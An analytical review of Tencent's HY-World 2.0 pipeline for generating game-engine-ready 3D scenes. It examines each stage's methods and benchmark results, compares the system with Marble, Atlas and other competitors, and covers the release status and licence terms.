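Distillation had already made WorldStereo 1.0 about 20 times faster. Zhang and colleagues cut the number of steps from 40 to 4. The fast model also ran the network once per step instead of twice, because it no longer needed a separate run to strengthen the effect of the prompt. The time to generate an 81-frame clip on eight H20 chips fell from 173 seconds to 9.

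For that version, the team distilled only the ordinary camera-guided model and attached the memories afterwards, because they had too little data with the well-aligned depth maps needed to train the memories. Version 2.0's picture memory needs camera poses but no position maps, and the team had many new Unreal Engine scenes. They could therefore keep the memories active during distillation and train the whole network.

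The distilled model matched the full one in picture accuracy, but its position error rose from 0.036 to 0.052, and its error along the whole path from 0.041 to 0.072. Both errors are about the same as those of the model without memories, 0.053 and 0.071, and only the rotation error is still clearly lower. Guo and colleagues nevertheless call the distilled model's camera control comparable. The position errors matter because the next stage assumes that every keyframe shows the view from the planned position.

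### Rebuilding a real place from one picture

A harder test asks whether the views add up to a correct 3D shape. Guo and colleagues gave each system one photograph from Tanks-and-Temples or MipNeRF360, two collections of real places. They compared the resulting point clouds with reference clouds computed from many real photographs. Precision is the percentage of generated points that lie close to the reference, and recall is the percentage of reference points that the generated cloud covers. The F1 score combines the two:

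F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

where P is precision and R is recall. A system that reproduces a few bricks perfectly has high precision but low recall, and its F1 score is low.

| System | Tanks-and-Temples: precision | Recall | F1 | MipNeRF360: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldStereo 2.0 | 43.62 | 41.02 | 41.43 | 43.19 | 65.32 | 51.27 |
| WorldStereo 2.0, distilled | 40.41 | 44.41 | 43.16 | 42.34 | 64.83 | 50.52 |
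| SEVA | 33.59 | 35.34 | 36.73 | 22.38 | 55.63 | 28.75 |
| Lyra | 50.38 | 28.67 | 32.54 | 30.02 | 58.60 | 36.05 |
| Gen3C | 46.73 | 25.51 | 31.24 | 23.28 | 75.37 | 35.26 |
| FlashWorld | 26.58 | 20.72 | 22.29 | 35.97 | 53.77 | 42.60 |

WorldStereo 2.0 had the highest F1 scores on both Tanks-and-Temples and MipNeRF360 because it combined reasonable precision with reasonable recall. Lyra's points were more precise on Tanks-and-Temples, and Gen3C had higher recall on MipNeRF360.

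Even so, more than half of its points were too far from the reference, partly because one photograph cannot determine the back of a building. A system can generate a convincing wall there and still score lower. The test also gave WorldStereo 2.0 only a single photograph, without the panorama and planned paths it receives in the full system. Guo and colleagues did not include WorldStereo 1.0 in the test, and they used harder camera paths than the earlier paper, so neither set of scores shows how much reconstruction improved between the versions.

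Two rows for Tanks-and-Temples also contain an arithmetical problem. For any one scene,

(P + R)/2 − F1 = (P − R)²/(2(P + R)),

which is never negative. The F1 score therefore cannot exceed the ordinary average of precision and recall, and the same holds after averaging all three over the same scenes. For SEVA, that average is 34.47, but the table gives an F1 score of 36.73, higher even than its precision and recall separately. For the distilled WorldStereo 2.0, the average is 42.41 and the F1 score 43.16.

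At least one number in each row must be wrong, or the three columns cover different sets of scenes. Either way, the full model leads SEVA, since its F1 score of 41.43 exceeds even SEVA's impossible score. The distilled model's advantage over the full model on this collection is less certain. If the distilled model's precision and recall are correct, its F1 score can be at most 42.41, so it would be less than one point ahead and possibly behind.

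## HY-World 2.0: from views to a 3D scene that a game engine can load

The fourth stage turns the town square's panorama and keyframes from the third stage into a 3D scene. On Nvidia H20 chips, estimating the depths and putting them on one scale took 102 seconds, and training the splats took 127 seconds, according to the *HY-World 2.0* report.

WorldMirror 2.0, which estimates the depths, can also be used on its own, for example on frames from a phone video of a real town square. It produces the same kinds of output as version 1.0, but the generator uses only the depth maps and normals because it already has the camera poses and trains its own splats. Poor depth maps therefore spoil generated scenes too, while poor splats affect only people who use WorldMirror 2.0 by itself.

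### Positions from −1 to 1

WorldMirror cuts each picture into patches and turns each patch into a token. The network also needs each token's row and column, because attention alone doesn't encode a patch's position. Version 1.0 used whole numbers for the rows and columns. A picture 8 patches high has rows 0 to 7. At twice the resolution it has rows 0 to 15, and a network trained only on the smaller size has never processed rows 8 to 15.

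Version 2.0 gives row i of a picture H patches high the position

x = (2i + 1)/H − 1

and treats the columns in the same way. With 8 patches, the first row is at 1/8 − 1 = −0.875, the second at −0.625 and the last at 0.875. With 16 patches, the rows run from −0.9375 to 0.9375 in steps of 0.125. A window halfway up the bakery is close to 0 in both pictures. The larger picture packs more rows into almost the same range, so the network mostly has to interpolate between familiar positions. Only the outermost rows lie slightly beyond them.

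### Checking depth against surface normals

Version 1.0 learned depth maps and normals separately, so it could predict a flat wall in one and a bumpy wall in the other. Version 2.0 also derives normals from its own depth maps during training. A program converts neighbouring pixels into 3D points, takes two short lines along the surface and computes the direction at right angles to both. The training then minimises

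L = average of arccos(n_depth · n_target)

over all valid pixels, where n_depth is the derived normal, n_target the correct one, and both have length 1. The result is the average angle between them.

If two points on the side of the green van are 1 centimetre apart and the depth of one is wrong by a millimetre, the surface between them tilts by almost 6 degrees. An error that is barely visible in the depth map therefore produces a clear penalty.

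For scenes rendered in Unreal Engine, the target normals come from the exact depths. For real photographs, another network estimates them one picture at a time. Guo and colleagues chose not to use estimated depths as targets because separate estimates contradict one another. Normals avoid this problem, but training on them alone would not penalize a wall that faces the right way at twice its true distance, so the training also uses measured depths.

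### Marking pixels that have no reliable depth

Many pixels outside the sky have no reliable depth either. A pixel in the bakery window may show the glass or the bread behind it, and a pixel on the van's outline may contain some van and some wall. Version 1.0 learned to predict a confidence score for each pixel, but users had to choose their own threshold for discarding unreliable ones.

Version 2.0 has an additional decoder that predicts the probability p that a pixel's depth is valid. If m is 1 for a valid pixel and 0 for an invalid one, the training loss for that pixel is

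−[m·log p + (1 − m)·log(1 − p)].

For a valid pixel, the loss is about 0.1 if the model predicts 0.9 and about 2.3 if it predicts 0.1. Rendered scenes come with exact labels. For real photographs, a program marks a pixel as invalid if it belongs to the sky, has an extreme depth or lies at a sudden jump in depth.

### Training on more sizes, and running on more chips

The team also changed the training. Version 1.0 used pictures of 100,000 to 250,000 pixels, and version 2.0 uses 50,000 to 500,000. Each chip now has a fixed budget, for example 25,000 tokens. If a picture takes t tokens, the largest number of views in one training example is

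N = min(48, 25,000/t), rounded down.

Ten pictures of 2,500 tokens each fill the budget. In version 1.0, the team chose the picture size and number of pictures independently, so it had to keep memory free for the rare case when both were large.

The team also split the geometry phase of training in two. The network first learns from the existing labels, then the team adds the check against normals and a larger share of rendered scenes. The splat decoder still trains last, but it now starts from the depth decoder's weights.

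Long videos need a lot of memory. On one H20 chip, with the number format of version 1.0, the network took 18 seconds for 128 pictures and ran out of memory at 256. Storing most numbers with half as many bits cut memory use by 30 to 40 per cent, and the chip could then process 256 pictures in 57 seconds. Four chips reduced the time to 17.5 seconds, but each needed 79 gigabytes of memory, compared with 75 for the single chip. A one-minute phone video at 30 frames a second has 1,800 frames, so staying within the largest size in this test would mean keeping about one frame in eight.

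### Where version 2.0 is better and where it is not

Guo and colleagues tested both versions at low (189 by 259 pixels), medium (378 by 518) and high (756 by 1,036) resolution. They tested the rival network π³ at medium resolution. The pose score reflects how many camera poses the network gets right at tolerances up to 30 degrees. Higher is better for the pose score and PSNR, and lower is better for the errors.

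| Measure | 1.0, medium | 1.0, high | 2.0, medium | 2.0, high | π³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose score | 86.13 | 66.29 | 86.48 | 86.89 | 85.90 |
| Point error, 7-Scenes | 0.043 | 0.079 | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.048 |
| Point error, NRGBD | 0.041 | 0.077 | 0.039 | 0.046 | 0.026 |
| Relative depth error | 0.178 | 0.195 | 0.167 | 0.162 | 0.151 |
| Normal error, ScanNet (degrees) | 13.8 | 17.6 | 12.3 | 12.5 | – |
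| PSNR of new views | 21.34 | 17.78 | 20.07 | 19.98 | – |

Version 2.0 improves most clearly at high resolution, where version 1.0 failed badly. The new way of numbering positions is a plausible cause, because the high-resolution pictures have about 780,000 pixels each, more than any picture used to train either version. But the team also trained version 2.0 on larger pictures and more rendered scenes. They did not test the numbering separately in a fully trained network, so its share of the gain is unknown.

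At medium resolution, most of the gains are small. Version 2.0 also does not always do better at high resolution than at medium. Its errors were slightly higher on the indoor scans in 7-Scenes and NRGBD, but its error on the scanned objects in DTU fell from 1.005 to 0.845. The extra pixels therefore seem more useful for objects than for indoor scenes.

π³ has a clear lead on NRGBD and a smaller one on depth. With poses, lens data and depth as extra input, WorldMirror 2.0's NRGBD error at medium resolution fell to 0.013. That result includes known depths, however, which someone with only a phone video does not have.

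New views rendered from the network's own splats got worse in version 2.0. At medium resolution, the typical pixel error rose from about 8.6 to 9.9 per cent of the brightness range, and version 1.0 at medium resolution has a higher PSNR than version 2.0 at any resolution. Guo and colleagues correctly stress that quality now stays stable across resolutions, but they do not explain the drop. Version 1.0 at medium resolution may still be the better choice for someone who wants splats from ordinary photographs in one pass.

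A test from outside Tencent also found weaknesses in these splats. *Genie Sim PanoWorld* (2026) describes an indoor scene generator and compares its splat decoder with several others on real panoramic video. In all three settings, its decoder did better than Depth Anything 3 and a model labelled HY-WM2.0, apparently WorldMirror 2.0. The task was difficult for WorldMirror 2.0, which Tencent did not design for panoramas. Neither result is strong evidence about HY-World 2.0's generated scenes, which get their splats by a slower method.

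### Putting every depth map on the same scale

The generator cuts the panorama into ordinary views, selects some of the keyframes and gives both sets of images, with their camera poses, to WorldMirror 2.0. In the examples that Guo and colleagues show, Depth Anything 3 and another network, MapAnything, produced less coherent point clouds than WorldMirror when given the same poses. But WorldMirror's depth maps don't line up with the point cloud that WorldNav made from the panorama, and they can be badly wrong in difficult outdoor scenes.

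For each keyframe, a program therefore draws the panorama's point cloud from the same camera pose. This gives a second depth map, with gaps wherever the cloud has no points. The program then looks for a scale γ and a shift β that bring WorldMirror's depth D closest to the second map:

D_aligned = γ·D + β.

In one keyframe, WorldMirror might estimate a depth of 2 for the bakery wall and 5 for a chimney behind it, while the panorama's point cloud places them at 5 and 11 metres. Setting γ = 2 and β = 1 makes both depths match. The keyframe also shows a bench that the van hid from the panorama, so the cloud has no points for it. WorldMirror estimates the bench's depth as 3, which the formula converts to 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 metres.

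The two maps should be compared only where they show the same surface. A camera behind the van sees its far side, but the panorama's cloud contains only the near side, drawn from the back. The two sides' normals point in roughly opposite directions, so the program ignores pixels whose normals differ by more than 90 degrees. It also ignores the sky, points of low confidence, stray points at edges and pixels with unusually large differences in depth. It then uses RANSAC, which fits γ and β to small random samples of the remaining pixels and keeps the fit that matches the most pixels.

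The program fits 1/D instead of D, which gives more weight to nearby surfaces, where a player is much more likely to notice an error. A 10-centimetre error at 2 metres changes 1/D almost a hundred times as much as the same error at 20 metres.

Some fits still fail, for example when the two maps have few pixels in common. To find them, the program applies every keyframe's fit to nine test depths and compares the results with the median over all keyframes. The fit in the example turns a depth of 4 into 9. If the median for that depth is also 9, a keyframe with γ = 3 and β = 1 gives 13, a deviation of 44 per cent. The program ranks the fits by their largest deviation and replaces each of the worst tenth with the nearest good fit from the same path. If every fit on a path is among the worst tenth, the program discards that path's depth maps.

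This rule always replaces a tenth of the fits, even when all of them are good. That does little harm, because neighbouring keyframes have similar values. But if a quarter of the fits are wrong, more than half of the wrong ones remain.

Guo and colleagues compared the whole procedure with video2world, another method for building scenes from generated pictures, on sets of 300 images. HY-World 2.0 took less than 2 minutes per scene, while video2world took about 5 hours. Video2world repeatedly shifts the point clouds to match one another, which is hard to divide among several chips. HY-World 2.0 treats the camera poses as known, so it only has to find two numbers per keyframe. The team compared the quality of the point clouds only by eye and judged it to be similar.

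A scale and a shift can move a surface closer to the camera or farther away but not sideways, so they cannot correct the position errors in WorldStereo 2.0's keyframes.

The keyframes can come from a source other than WorldStereo, as long as their poses are known. In *WorldExpand*, Yin and colleagues replaced WorldStereo's keyframes with four new panoramas and used WorldMirror 2.0 and HY-World 2.0's splat training for the rest of the pipeline.

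### Training splats without debris in the sky

Once the depths are consistent, a program converts them into points and adds them to the panorama's point cloud. If several points fall in the same small cube, it keeps one. The remaining points are the starting positions for the splats.

Each splat in HY-World 2.0 has one fixed colour, whereas the splats of Kerbl and colleagues can change colour with the viewing direction. Guo and colleagues found that generated pictures contain hardly any such changes, and that allowing the splats to change colour anyway produced odd colours in new views. The drawback of fixed colours is that a polished table looks equally bright from every side.

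Choosing the number of splats was harder. The cloud has too many points on flat surfaces such as plaster and too few on fine detail such as cobbles. Keeping 6 million splats gives good pictures but slows drawing. Thinning the cloud evenly to 1 million makes drawing fast but blurs the detail, because the cobbles lose as many points as the plaster.

The usual remedy is to start with few splats and add more during training by copying or splitting them where the picture still needs large corrections. This restores the cobbles but leaves stray splats in the sky. The aligned depth maps keep splats close to the surface of the bakery wall, but the sky has no depth map. A blue splat can therefore float 10 metres above the square and still match the sky behind it in the training pictures. From another position, it looks like a blue smudge in front of a roof. To prevent this, the team separates the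 sky from the rest of the cloud and adds splats only to the rest.

To remove unnecessary splats, they use a method called MaskGaussian. Every splat gets a learned probability of being switched on. Each time the program draws the scene, it uses these probabilities to set a switch M for each splat to 1 or 0, and the pixel's colour becomes

C = M₁c₁α₁ + M₂c₂α₂(1 − M₁α₁) + …

In the earlier example, a red splat with an opacity of 0.6 lay in front of a blue one with an opacity of 0.5, and the blue one supplied 20 per cent of the colour. If the red splat is off, the blue one supplies 50 per cent. The training adds a penalty

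L_mask = λ·(share of splats switched on)²,

so a splat stays on only if the pictures would suffer without it. The program can calculate how the picture would change if a switched-off splat came back, so a splat can recover later in training. It deletes those whose probability stays close to zero.

Guo and colleagues tested these steps on ten scenes, with 20 test views each:

| Splat training | Splats (millions) | PSNR |
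|---|---|---|
| Random points from the cloud | 6.000 | 25.176 |
| Evenly thinned cloud | 1.000 | 24.504 |
| Thinned, then growing everywhere | 5.254 | 25.158 |
| The same with learned masks | 1.383 | 25.017 |
| The same, growing outside the sky only | 1.381 | 25.023 |

The final method uses 77 per cent fewer splats than the first and loses 0.153 decibels. The typical pixel error rises only from 5.5 to 5.6 per cent of the brightness range, which is a very good trade for a game that has to redraw the scene many times a second. Nearly all of the saving comes from the masks. Keeping growth out of the sky makes almost no difference to either number, so the support for that rule is the reasoning about missing depths. The error is averaged over whole pictures, so a few smudges that a player would notice at once may barely change it.

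During training, the program compares each drawing with its picture, as in ordinary splat fitting, and also checks the geometry:

L_geo = λ_d·|D̂ − D_aligned| + λ_n·(1 − cos θ).

D̂ is the depth of the drawn splats, and θ is the angle between their surface normal and one estimated by MoGe-2, the network that also supplied the panorama's depths. The program has aligned depth maps only for the selected keyframes, but it can use normals for all the pictures because they need no alignment. Another penalty discourages long, needle-shaped splats. These geometric checks affect the collision mesh as well as the scene's appearance, because the mesh comes from the depth of the splats.

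### A mesh for collisions

To make the mesh, a program draws the finished splats from every training view and saves a depth map for each. It then divides the space into a regular grid and combines the depth maps by storing, at each grid point, the average signed distance to the nearest visible surface. If three depth maps put the bakery wall 1, 3 and 5 centimetres behind a grid point, the stored value is +3 centimetres.

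The program cuts off large values so the front of the bakery doesn't affect the other side of the building. The result is a truncated signed distance function, or TSDF. Marching cubes then converts the grid into triangles, as in Hunyuan3D 2.0.

Averaging smooths out small disagreements between the views. The program also deletes small disconnected pieces, since an invisible speck in the air could stop a player in the middle of the square. Finally, it reduces the number of triangles so the mesh loads quickly.

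Tencent combines splats for display with meshes for physics, and Motphys' *3DGS Support* describes a robot simulator that works in a similar way.

The two layers have to match closely. If the mesh lies a few centimetres below the visible cobbles, a character's feet sink into them. Thin railings can also disappear from the mesh when the grid is too coarse or the mesh is simplified too much, and the player then walks through a railing that is still visible. Guo and colleagues show characters climbing stairs and moving through rooms, but they report no measurements of the mesh's accuracy.

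### What WorldLens adds

WorldLens is Tencent's program for displaying the splats and letting a character explore the scene. The *HY-World 2.0* report describes it in only a few lines and contains no separate tests of it. Its listed features are collision detection, support for characters, automatic lighting and a design that doesn't depend on one game engine.

A character must be lit to match the scene because the two usually come from different sources. A knight modelled in white studio light would look pasted into the square at sunset. WorldLens uses image-based lighting, in which a picture of the surroundings serves as the light source. World Labs' *4DGS World Foundation Model Scene Integration with Relighting* explains the method with a recorded performer in a Marble scene. The program captures the surroundings in a small picture covering all directions, reduces it to a few numbers that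 describe the broad pattern of light, and uses these to light the performer. The knight would be tinted orange on the side facing the sunset, but such a rough description cannot produce sharp shadows.

The square itself does not change in response. Training fits the splats' colours to finished pictures, so those colours include sunlight and shadow. If the knight lights a torch, the scene has no separate record of the bakery wall's paint and surface from which to calculate its appearance in the new light. In HunyuanWorld 1.0, the sky was a separate layer that could serve as a changing light source, according to The Decoder's *Tencent releases Hunyuan World Model 1.0 Lite*.

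### What a player can do in the square

Developers can export the meshes, splats and point clouds to the game engines Unity and Unreal Engine, according to KrASIA's *Tencent's HY-World 2.0 moves AI beyond video into editable 3D worlds*. The collision mesh is enough for walking across the cobbles or bouncing a ball off the van, because both depend only on where the surfaces are.

Driving the van away would be harder, because the files don't store it as a separate object. Its tyres continue into the ground without a boundary. The scene is "editable" only in the sense that a developer can change its triangles or splats. If the developer cut the van out by hand, its shadow would stay on the cobbles, and there might be a hole where it had stood.

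The scene has no moving parts either. If the bakery door is closed in the generated pictures, it becomes part of the wall. If it is open, the mesh has a doorway, but the door still can't move. The developer has to build a new door, attach a hinge and specify how far it opens.

WorldNav's outlines of the landmarks could help to separate objects, but the system uses them only to plan camera paths.

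*WorldAct* (Hu, Guo et al., 2026) describes a way to separate the objects afterwards. It classes HY-World and Marble scenes as monolithic, with all the objects fused together. It also lists mass and friction among the properties that a plain splat scene lacks.

In WorldAct, a vision-language model looks through views of the scene and lists objects someone might want to handle, such as jars and pillows. SAM 3 outlines them in every view, and a program works out which splats belong to each object. Those splats show only the visible part of the object, so the program uses them mainly to mark the object's position. Another model, SAM3D, generates a complete object from the clearest view.

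Meanwhile, the program removes the original splats, fills the hole in the background and builds a new collision mesh with flattened floors and walls. It then adjusts each new object's position, angle and size until the object matches the old outlines and rests on the surface below without sinking in. The conversion takes about an hour on one gaming graphics card, five times as long as HY-World 2.0 takes to generate the scene on data-centre chips.

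Hu and colleagues tested this on four HY-World 2.0 scenes and six from Marble, in which people had marked the objects that should be usable. WorldAct extracted 71 per cent of these objects from the HY-World scenes and 79 per cent from the Marble ones. Without the vision-language model, it extracted 8 and 24 per cent respectively. The two sets contained different rooms, so the gap between 71 and 79 does not show that Marble's objects are easier to separate. In both sets, a developer would still have to find the objects that WorldAct missed.

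## How HY-World 2.0 performs as a whole and how it was received

HY-World 2.0 takes 712 seconds to build a scene from a prompt. The *HY-World 2.0* report divides the time as follows:

| Stage | Seconds | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Panorama (HY-Pano 2.0) | 15 | 2% |
| Camera paths (WorldNav) | 182 | 26% |
| New views (WorldStereo 2.0) | 286 | 40% |
| Depth estimation and alignment (WorldMirror 2.0) | 102 | 14% |
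| Splat training | 127 | 18% |
| Total | 712 | 100% |

A scene takes 712 seconds, or nearly 12 minutes, though Guo and colleagues write that it requires "only 10 minutes". The difference hardly matters to someone who builds a game level once and uses it for months. A designer who wants to try twenty prompts will care more about the panorama time in the first row. The panorama is ready after 15 seconds and already shows the style and layout, so the designer can reject a bad one without waiting the other 697 seconds.

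Planning the camera paths takes longer than training the splats, although it adds nothing that a player will see.

### What an outside user needs

The table lists the type of chip, Nvidia's H20, but not how many the team used. They must have used several, because they split the work of the panorama model, the view generator and WorldMirror across chips. They also saved time by computing with less precise numbers and by reusing intermediate results from one denoising step in the next.

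The number of chips can be estimated from the earlier WorldStereo 1.0, whose fast version took 9 seconds per clip on eight H20s. If WorldNav plans all 35 camera paths, 286 seconds works out to about 8 seconds per path. Eight chips is therefore a reasonable guess, though the two models differ and many scenes will have fewer paths. If the guess is right, and the three stages that the team split across chips take eight times as long on one chip while the other two take the same time as before, one H20 would need about an hour per scene.

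Memory is a stricter limit than time, because a model that doesn't fit in the chip's memory can't run. Guo and colleagues report that WorldMirror 2.0 used 15.1 gigabytes for 32 pictures and 25.1 for 64, at medium resolution and with most numbers stored in 16 bits. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes could therefore handle the smaller set but not quite the larger one. Adding more cards would save time but would hardly reduce the memory each card needs.

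One home user, cocktailpeanut, reported running the demonstrations with less memory, about 8 to 10 gigabytes, using the program's low-memory setting. The post, *WorldMirror 2.0 lets you construct 3D from image/video assets*, appeared on the site of Pinokio, a program for installing AI tools on one's own computer. The user thought that fewer input frames might lower the figure further, but had not tried it.

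The runtime table has no memory figures for generating a scene from a prompt, but Voyager, Tencent's earlier view generator, needed at least 60 gigabytes. The planning stage also runs three networks from other developers, though they don't all have to be in memory at once. A single gaming card can reconstruct a real room from photographs, but it may not have enough memory to generate a scene from a prompt.

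Displaying a finished scene is much easier. The scenes in Tencent's splat test averaged 1.38 million splats, a number that a graphics card could already draw smoothly in 2023. Each splat needs 14 numbers: three for its position, three for its size, four for its rotation, three for its colour and one for its opacity. At four bytes per number, an average scene takes up about 77 megabytes before compression.

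### Marble and the claim of comparable results

In the abstract of their report, Guo and colleagues describe HY-World 2.0 as "delivering results comparable to the closed-source model Marble". World Labs opened Marble, a commercial service, to the public on 12 November 2025 (*Marble, our frontier multimodal world model, is available to everyone starting today*, 2025). Users can start from text, a picture, a video or a rough 3D layout, according to Product Hunt's *Marble by World Labs* (2025). Marble returns a scene made of splats, which users can export as splats or meshes.

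Customers pay with credits, and World Labs runs the model on its own computers. Outsiders can judge the scenes it generates but can't examine or retrain the model.

Marble also has editing tools that let a user change the panorama, expand a scene beyond its edge, combine several scenes and record a camera flight through them. World Labs' *Release notes* (2026) report that exported scenes began to roughly match real-world units in January 2026. This saves a game developer from working out how tall a doorway should be. Tencent compared only the generated scenes, so these tools did not affect Marble's results.

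Guo and colleagues first compared the two systems on the same panoramas, then on the same ordinary pictures, from which each system made its own panorama. The first comparison is the better test of 3D quality because any difference must come from the stages after the panorama.

In the pictures Guo and colleagues show, Marble often departs from the input, even in areas that the input covers. When the viewpoint moves far, Marble's scenes blur or lose parts, while the fences, cars and arcade machines in HY-World 2.0's scenes keep their shape. Guo and colleagues conclude that HY-World 2.0 outperforms Marble in detail and geometric consistency, a stronger claim than the one in their abstract. For scenes made from ordinary pictures, they claim comparable quality and more complete scenes.

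Following the input closely is an advantage for a studio that wants its own concept art turned into a level. But the evidence is only a selection of images. It includes no overall score, so readers can't tell how often Marble produced the better scene, and no blind study in which people chose between the two.

When the team chose among versions of WorldStereo 2.0, they gave user studies priority over automatic scores, reasoning that the usual scores don't match human perception well. By that standard, the comparison with Marble lacks the most useful test, a user study.

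### Marble changed before HY-World 2.0 came out

Guo and colleagues tested Marble 1.0 as it stood on 30 March 2026. Three days later, World Labs added Marble 1.1 and Marble 1.1 Plus, so the comparison was already one version behind when Tencent released HY-World 2.0 in mid-April. The Product Hunt listing advertised better lighting and larger scales for version 1.1. Larger scenes might have helped Marble with long camera movements, where Tencent found it weakest. World Labs kept version 1.0 available, so others could still repeat the original test.

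On 1 September, World Labs introduced *Atlas* (2026), a model intended to power future versions of Marble. Later that month the company announced that it was joining the chip maker AMD. It released Atlas on 12 November and now presents it as its latest world model.

HY-World 2.0 passes a scene through a chain of separate models. Atlas uses a single model for most of this work. It takes a sequence of text, pictures and depth maps, with a camera pose for each picture and depth map. It generates the next item by removing noise, based on the earlier items, and adds it to the sequence. For example, if a user asks for the view behind a cottage, Atlas can produce both the picture and its depth map. It turns such depth maps into a point cloud and then into splats, the format Marble uses.

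Atlas can also work from photographs of a real place. World Labs gave it one ground-level picture of a garden and asked for a view from the air. Atlas reproduced the garden and invented everything around it. It also reproduced the cottage next to the garden when given a second picture, and the main house when given a third.

World Labs tested how accurately Atlas locates surfaces when given the camera poses, a task that WorldMirror 2.0 performs in HY-World 2.0. Atlas's relative error averaged 2.53 per cent over seven datasets, compared with 2.87 per cent for the best of five competing models. One competitor did better on Tanks-and-Temples, at 4.02 per cent against Atlas's 4.24. Tencent reported WorldMirror 2.0's point errors as distances rather than percentages, so the results don't show which of the two models is more accurate.

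In a second test, people judged which of two models had followed a camera path better, and Atlas received between 75 and 94 per cent of votes against five general video models. Those models were given the path as a written description, while Atlas was given exact camera poses. World Labs acknowledges that better prompts might have helped some of the video models. WorldStereo 2.0 would have been a closer comparison because it also takes exact poses.

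Tencent's claim therefore applies to Marble as it was in March 2026. It is little help to a buyer in December choosing between HY-World 2.0 and World Labs' current products.

### Tests by developers of competing systems

*ABot-3DWorld 0* (2026), a July paper on another 3D scene generator, is the more useful outside test because it includes both HY-World 2.0 and Marble. The generator's developers followed the procedure from Tencent's comparison. They made a panorama from text or a single picture and gave it to each system, which they ran with its default settings.

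The scores compare ABot-3DWorld 0 only with HY-World 2.0. ABot-3DWorld 0 did better on the two measures its developers consider most informative about world generation. HY-World 2.0 scored slightly higher on Q-Align, one of the quality ratings Tencent uses. On CLIP-IQA+, another automatic rating of picture quality, HY-World 2.0 scored higher outdoors, while ABot-3DWorld 0 scored higher indoors and overall. The two systems are therefore close in picture quality, even in a test designed by a competitor.

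Marble appears only in an image comparison of indoor, street, scenic and aerial scenes. The ABot developers found that Marble and HY-World 2.0 both produced sharp, competitive views and failed in the same ways. Both left holes in areas that the input barely showed, blurred fine structures, and distorted shapes when the camera moved far from the original viewpoint. Guo and colleagues had described blur and missing geometry as Marble's problem. The ABot images are also selected examples, but they support the modest claim in Tencent's abstract better than the stronger one in the body of the report.

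HY-World 2.0 did much worse against VALERANT, the system that explores a scene one move at a time. Qiao and colleagues converted both systems' outputs into splat scenes and had people and a vision-language model compare them. HY-World 2.0 received 16.67 per cent of the human votes and 20 per cent of the model's.

The vision-language model rated visual quality, 3D consistency, the coherence of the camera's route and how much the place looked like a game scene. The last two criteria favour a system built to walk through game maps, but VALERANT won by a wide margin with people as well as with the model. Qiao and colleagues suspect that HY-World 2.0's later stages carry over contradictions from the panorama, such as a roof that doesn't fit the wall below it, and can make them worse.

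Both results can be true. The ABot test found small differences in the quality of individual pictures, and each picture can look good even if the parts of the scene don't fit together. A level designer should walk through a generated scene before accepting it, and look especially behind the larger objects.

*SpatialBench* (2026) included WorldMirror in a broad comparison of networks that reconstruct scenes from photographs, including VGGT, MapAnything and four sizes of Depth Anything 3. WorldMirror has thus become one of the models other researchers use to judge this kind of work. The benchmark tests how well a network recovers existing places, so it can't show how good HY-World 2.0's invented places are.

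### Press coverage and use in games

News coverage of the release concentrated on the file format. CnTechPost's *Tencent open-sources HY-World 2.0 to turn text into playable 3D worlds* (2026), published on 16 April, emphasised that the results work in mainstream game engines. KrASIA's headline used the phrase "editable 3D worlds", which overstates how editable the scenes are, because their objects are fused together.

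CnTechPost attributed the description "complete and usable 3D worlds" to Tencent and illustrated its article with a screenshot from the Hunyuan website. It expected the release to change how game developers work and to make 3D content much easier to create. The prediction about easier creation is more convincing for people who lack 3D modelling skills than for people who lack data-centre chips.

The Pinokio post's author called WorldMirror 2.0 one half of HY-World 2.0 and recommended it as a tool in its own right. The post also lists common questions, starting with whether a user can generate the world in real time. The confusion is understandable, since the previous release, HY-World 1.5, did generate worlds in real time.

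Researchers have also built on the system, as with WorldAct and WorldExpand.

Guo and colleagues present games as an application the system enables, but their playable examples are test scenes rather than levels from a commercial game. A studio would also need time beyond the 712 seconds to repair holes and separate objects.

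## What Tencent released and what the licences allow

A studio needs the files and permission to use them to run HY-World 2.0 on its own computers. Most of the files were not yet available when Tencent announced the system on 16 April 2026, although Guo and colleagues write in the abstract of their report that they "release all model weights, code, and technical details".

### One model in April, the rest promised

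King of Computer Media's *Tencent open source HY-World 2.0* (2026), an article on a Taiwanese technology site, gives the status of each part that day.

| Part of HY-World 2.0 | Status on 16 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Technical report | Available |
| WorldMirror 2.0: weights and code to run it | Available |
| HY-Pano 2.0, the panorama model | Promised |
| WorldStereo 2.0, the view generator | Promised |
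| Code for the full process, including WorldNav's path planning | Promised |
| WorldLens, training code, training data | Not on the list |

Users could already reconstruct real places with WorldMirror 2.0, a fairly small model of about 1.2 billion parameters. But to generate a scene from a sentence, they had to join the queue for a free trial on Tencent's website.

On 3 May, Machine Herald (2026), a news site with AI-written articles, reported that Tencent's Hugging Face page still listed the two missing models and the full generation code as coming soon. If so, the abstract was premature by at least 17 days.

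ABot-3DWorld 0 includes a comparison with Tencent's system, published in July, that probably used the generation code. But the tests may have been run on Tencent's website instead, so the comparison doesn't establish when any part was released. Anyone who plans to run the whole system should check that Tencent's repository contains all three promised parts.

The promised code was only for running the finished models, whereas Hunyuan3D 2.1 also came with training code. A developer who wants to adapt WorldStereo 2.0 to hospital corridors, for example, has to write a training program from the description in the report and find suitable videos. The report is detailed enough to make this possible, so Tencent came closer to keeping its promise of "technical details" than its promise of all code.

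### The Hunyuan3D 2.0 licence

HY-World 2.0 has its own community licence, separate from the one for Hunyuan3D 2.0, the object generator from January 2025. Tencent's terms vary between models, but the Hunyuan3D 2.0 licence is a good example of how the company writes them.

In that licence, Tencent (2025) lets users run, copy, modify and share the model without paying royalties, and small companies can sell what they make with it. Users own their modified versions of the model, and Tencent claims no rights in the objects they generate.

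These permissions do not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. The exclusion also covers generated objects, so a user in Canada may not distribute or display them in those places.

A company needs separate permission, which Tencent can refuse, if its products together had more than 1 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the model's release. For Hunyuan3D 2.0, that month was December 2024. A company whose weather app had 2 million users that month would have needed permission for any use of the model. Because the month is fixed, a studio that had 50,000 players then and has 5 million now still appears not to need permission.

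Tencent also forbids using Hunyuan3D 2.0 or its output to improve any AI model except Hunyuan3D 2.0 and models derived from it.

A separate list of banned uses includes military purposes and high-stakes automated decisions in fields such as medicine, credit and law enforcement. It also bans uses that disrespect the moral standards of other countries, a rule so vague that a horror game could break it in some countries. People who publish generated material must clearly label it as machine-made. Tencent reserves the right to update the list, so it could ban a use after a project has begun.

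Anyone who passes the model on has to include the licence and mark the files they have changed. A company that builds a service on the model must tell its customers who provides the service and that Tencent does not endorse it.

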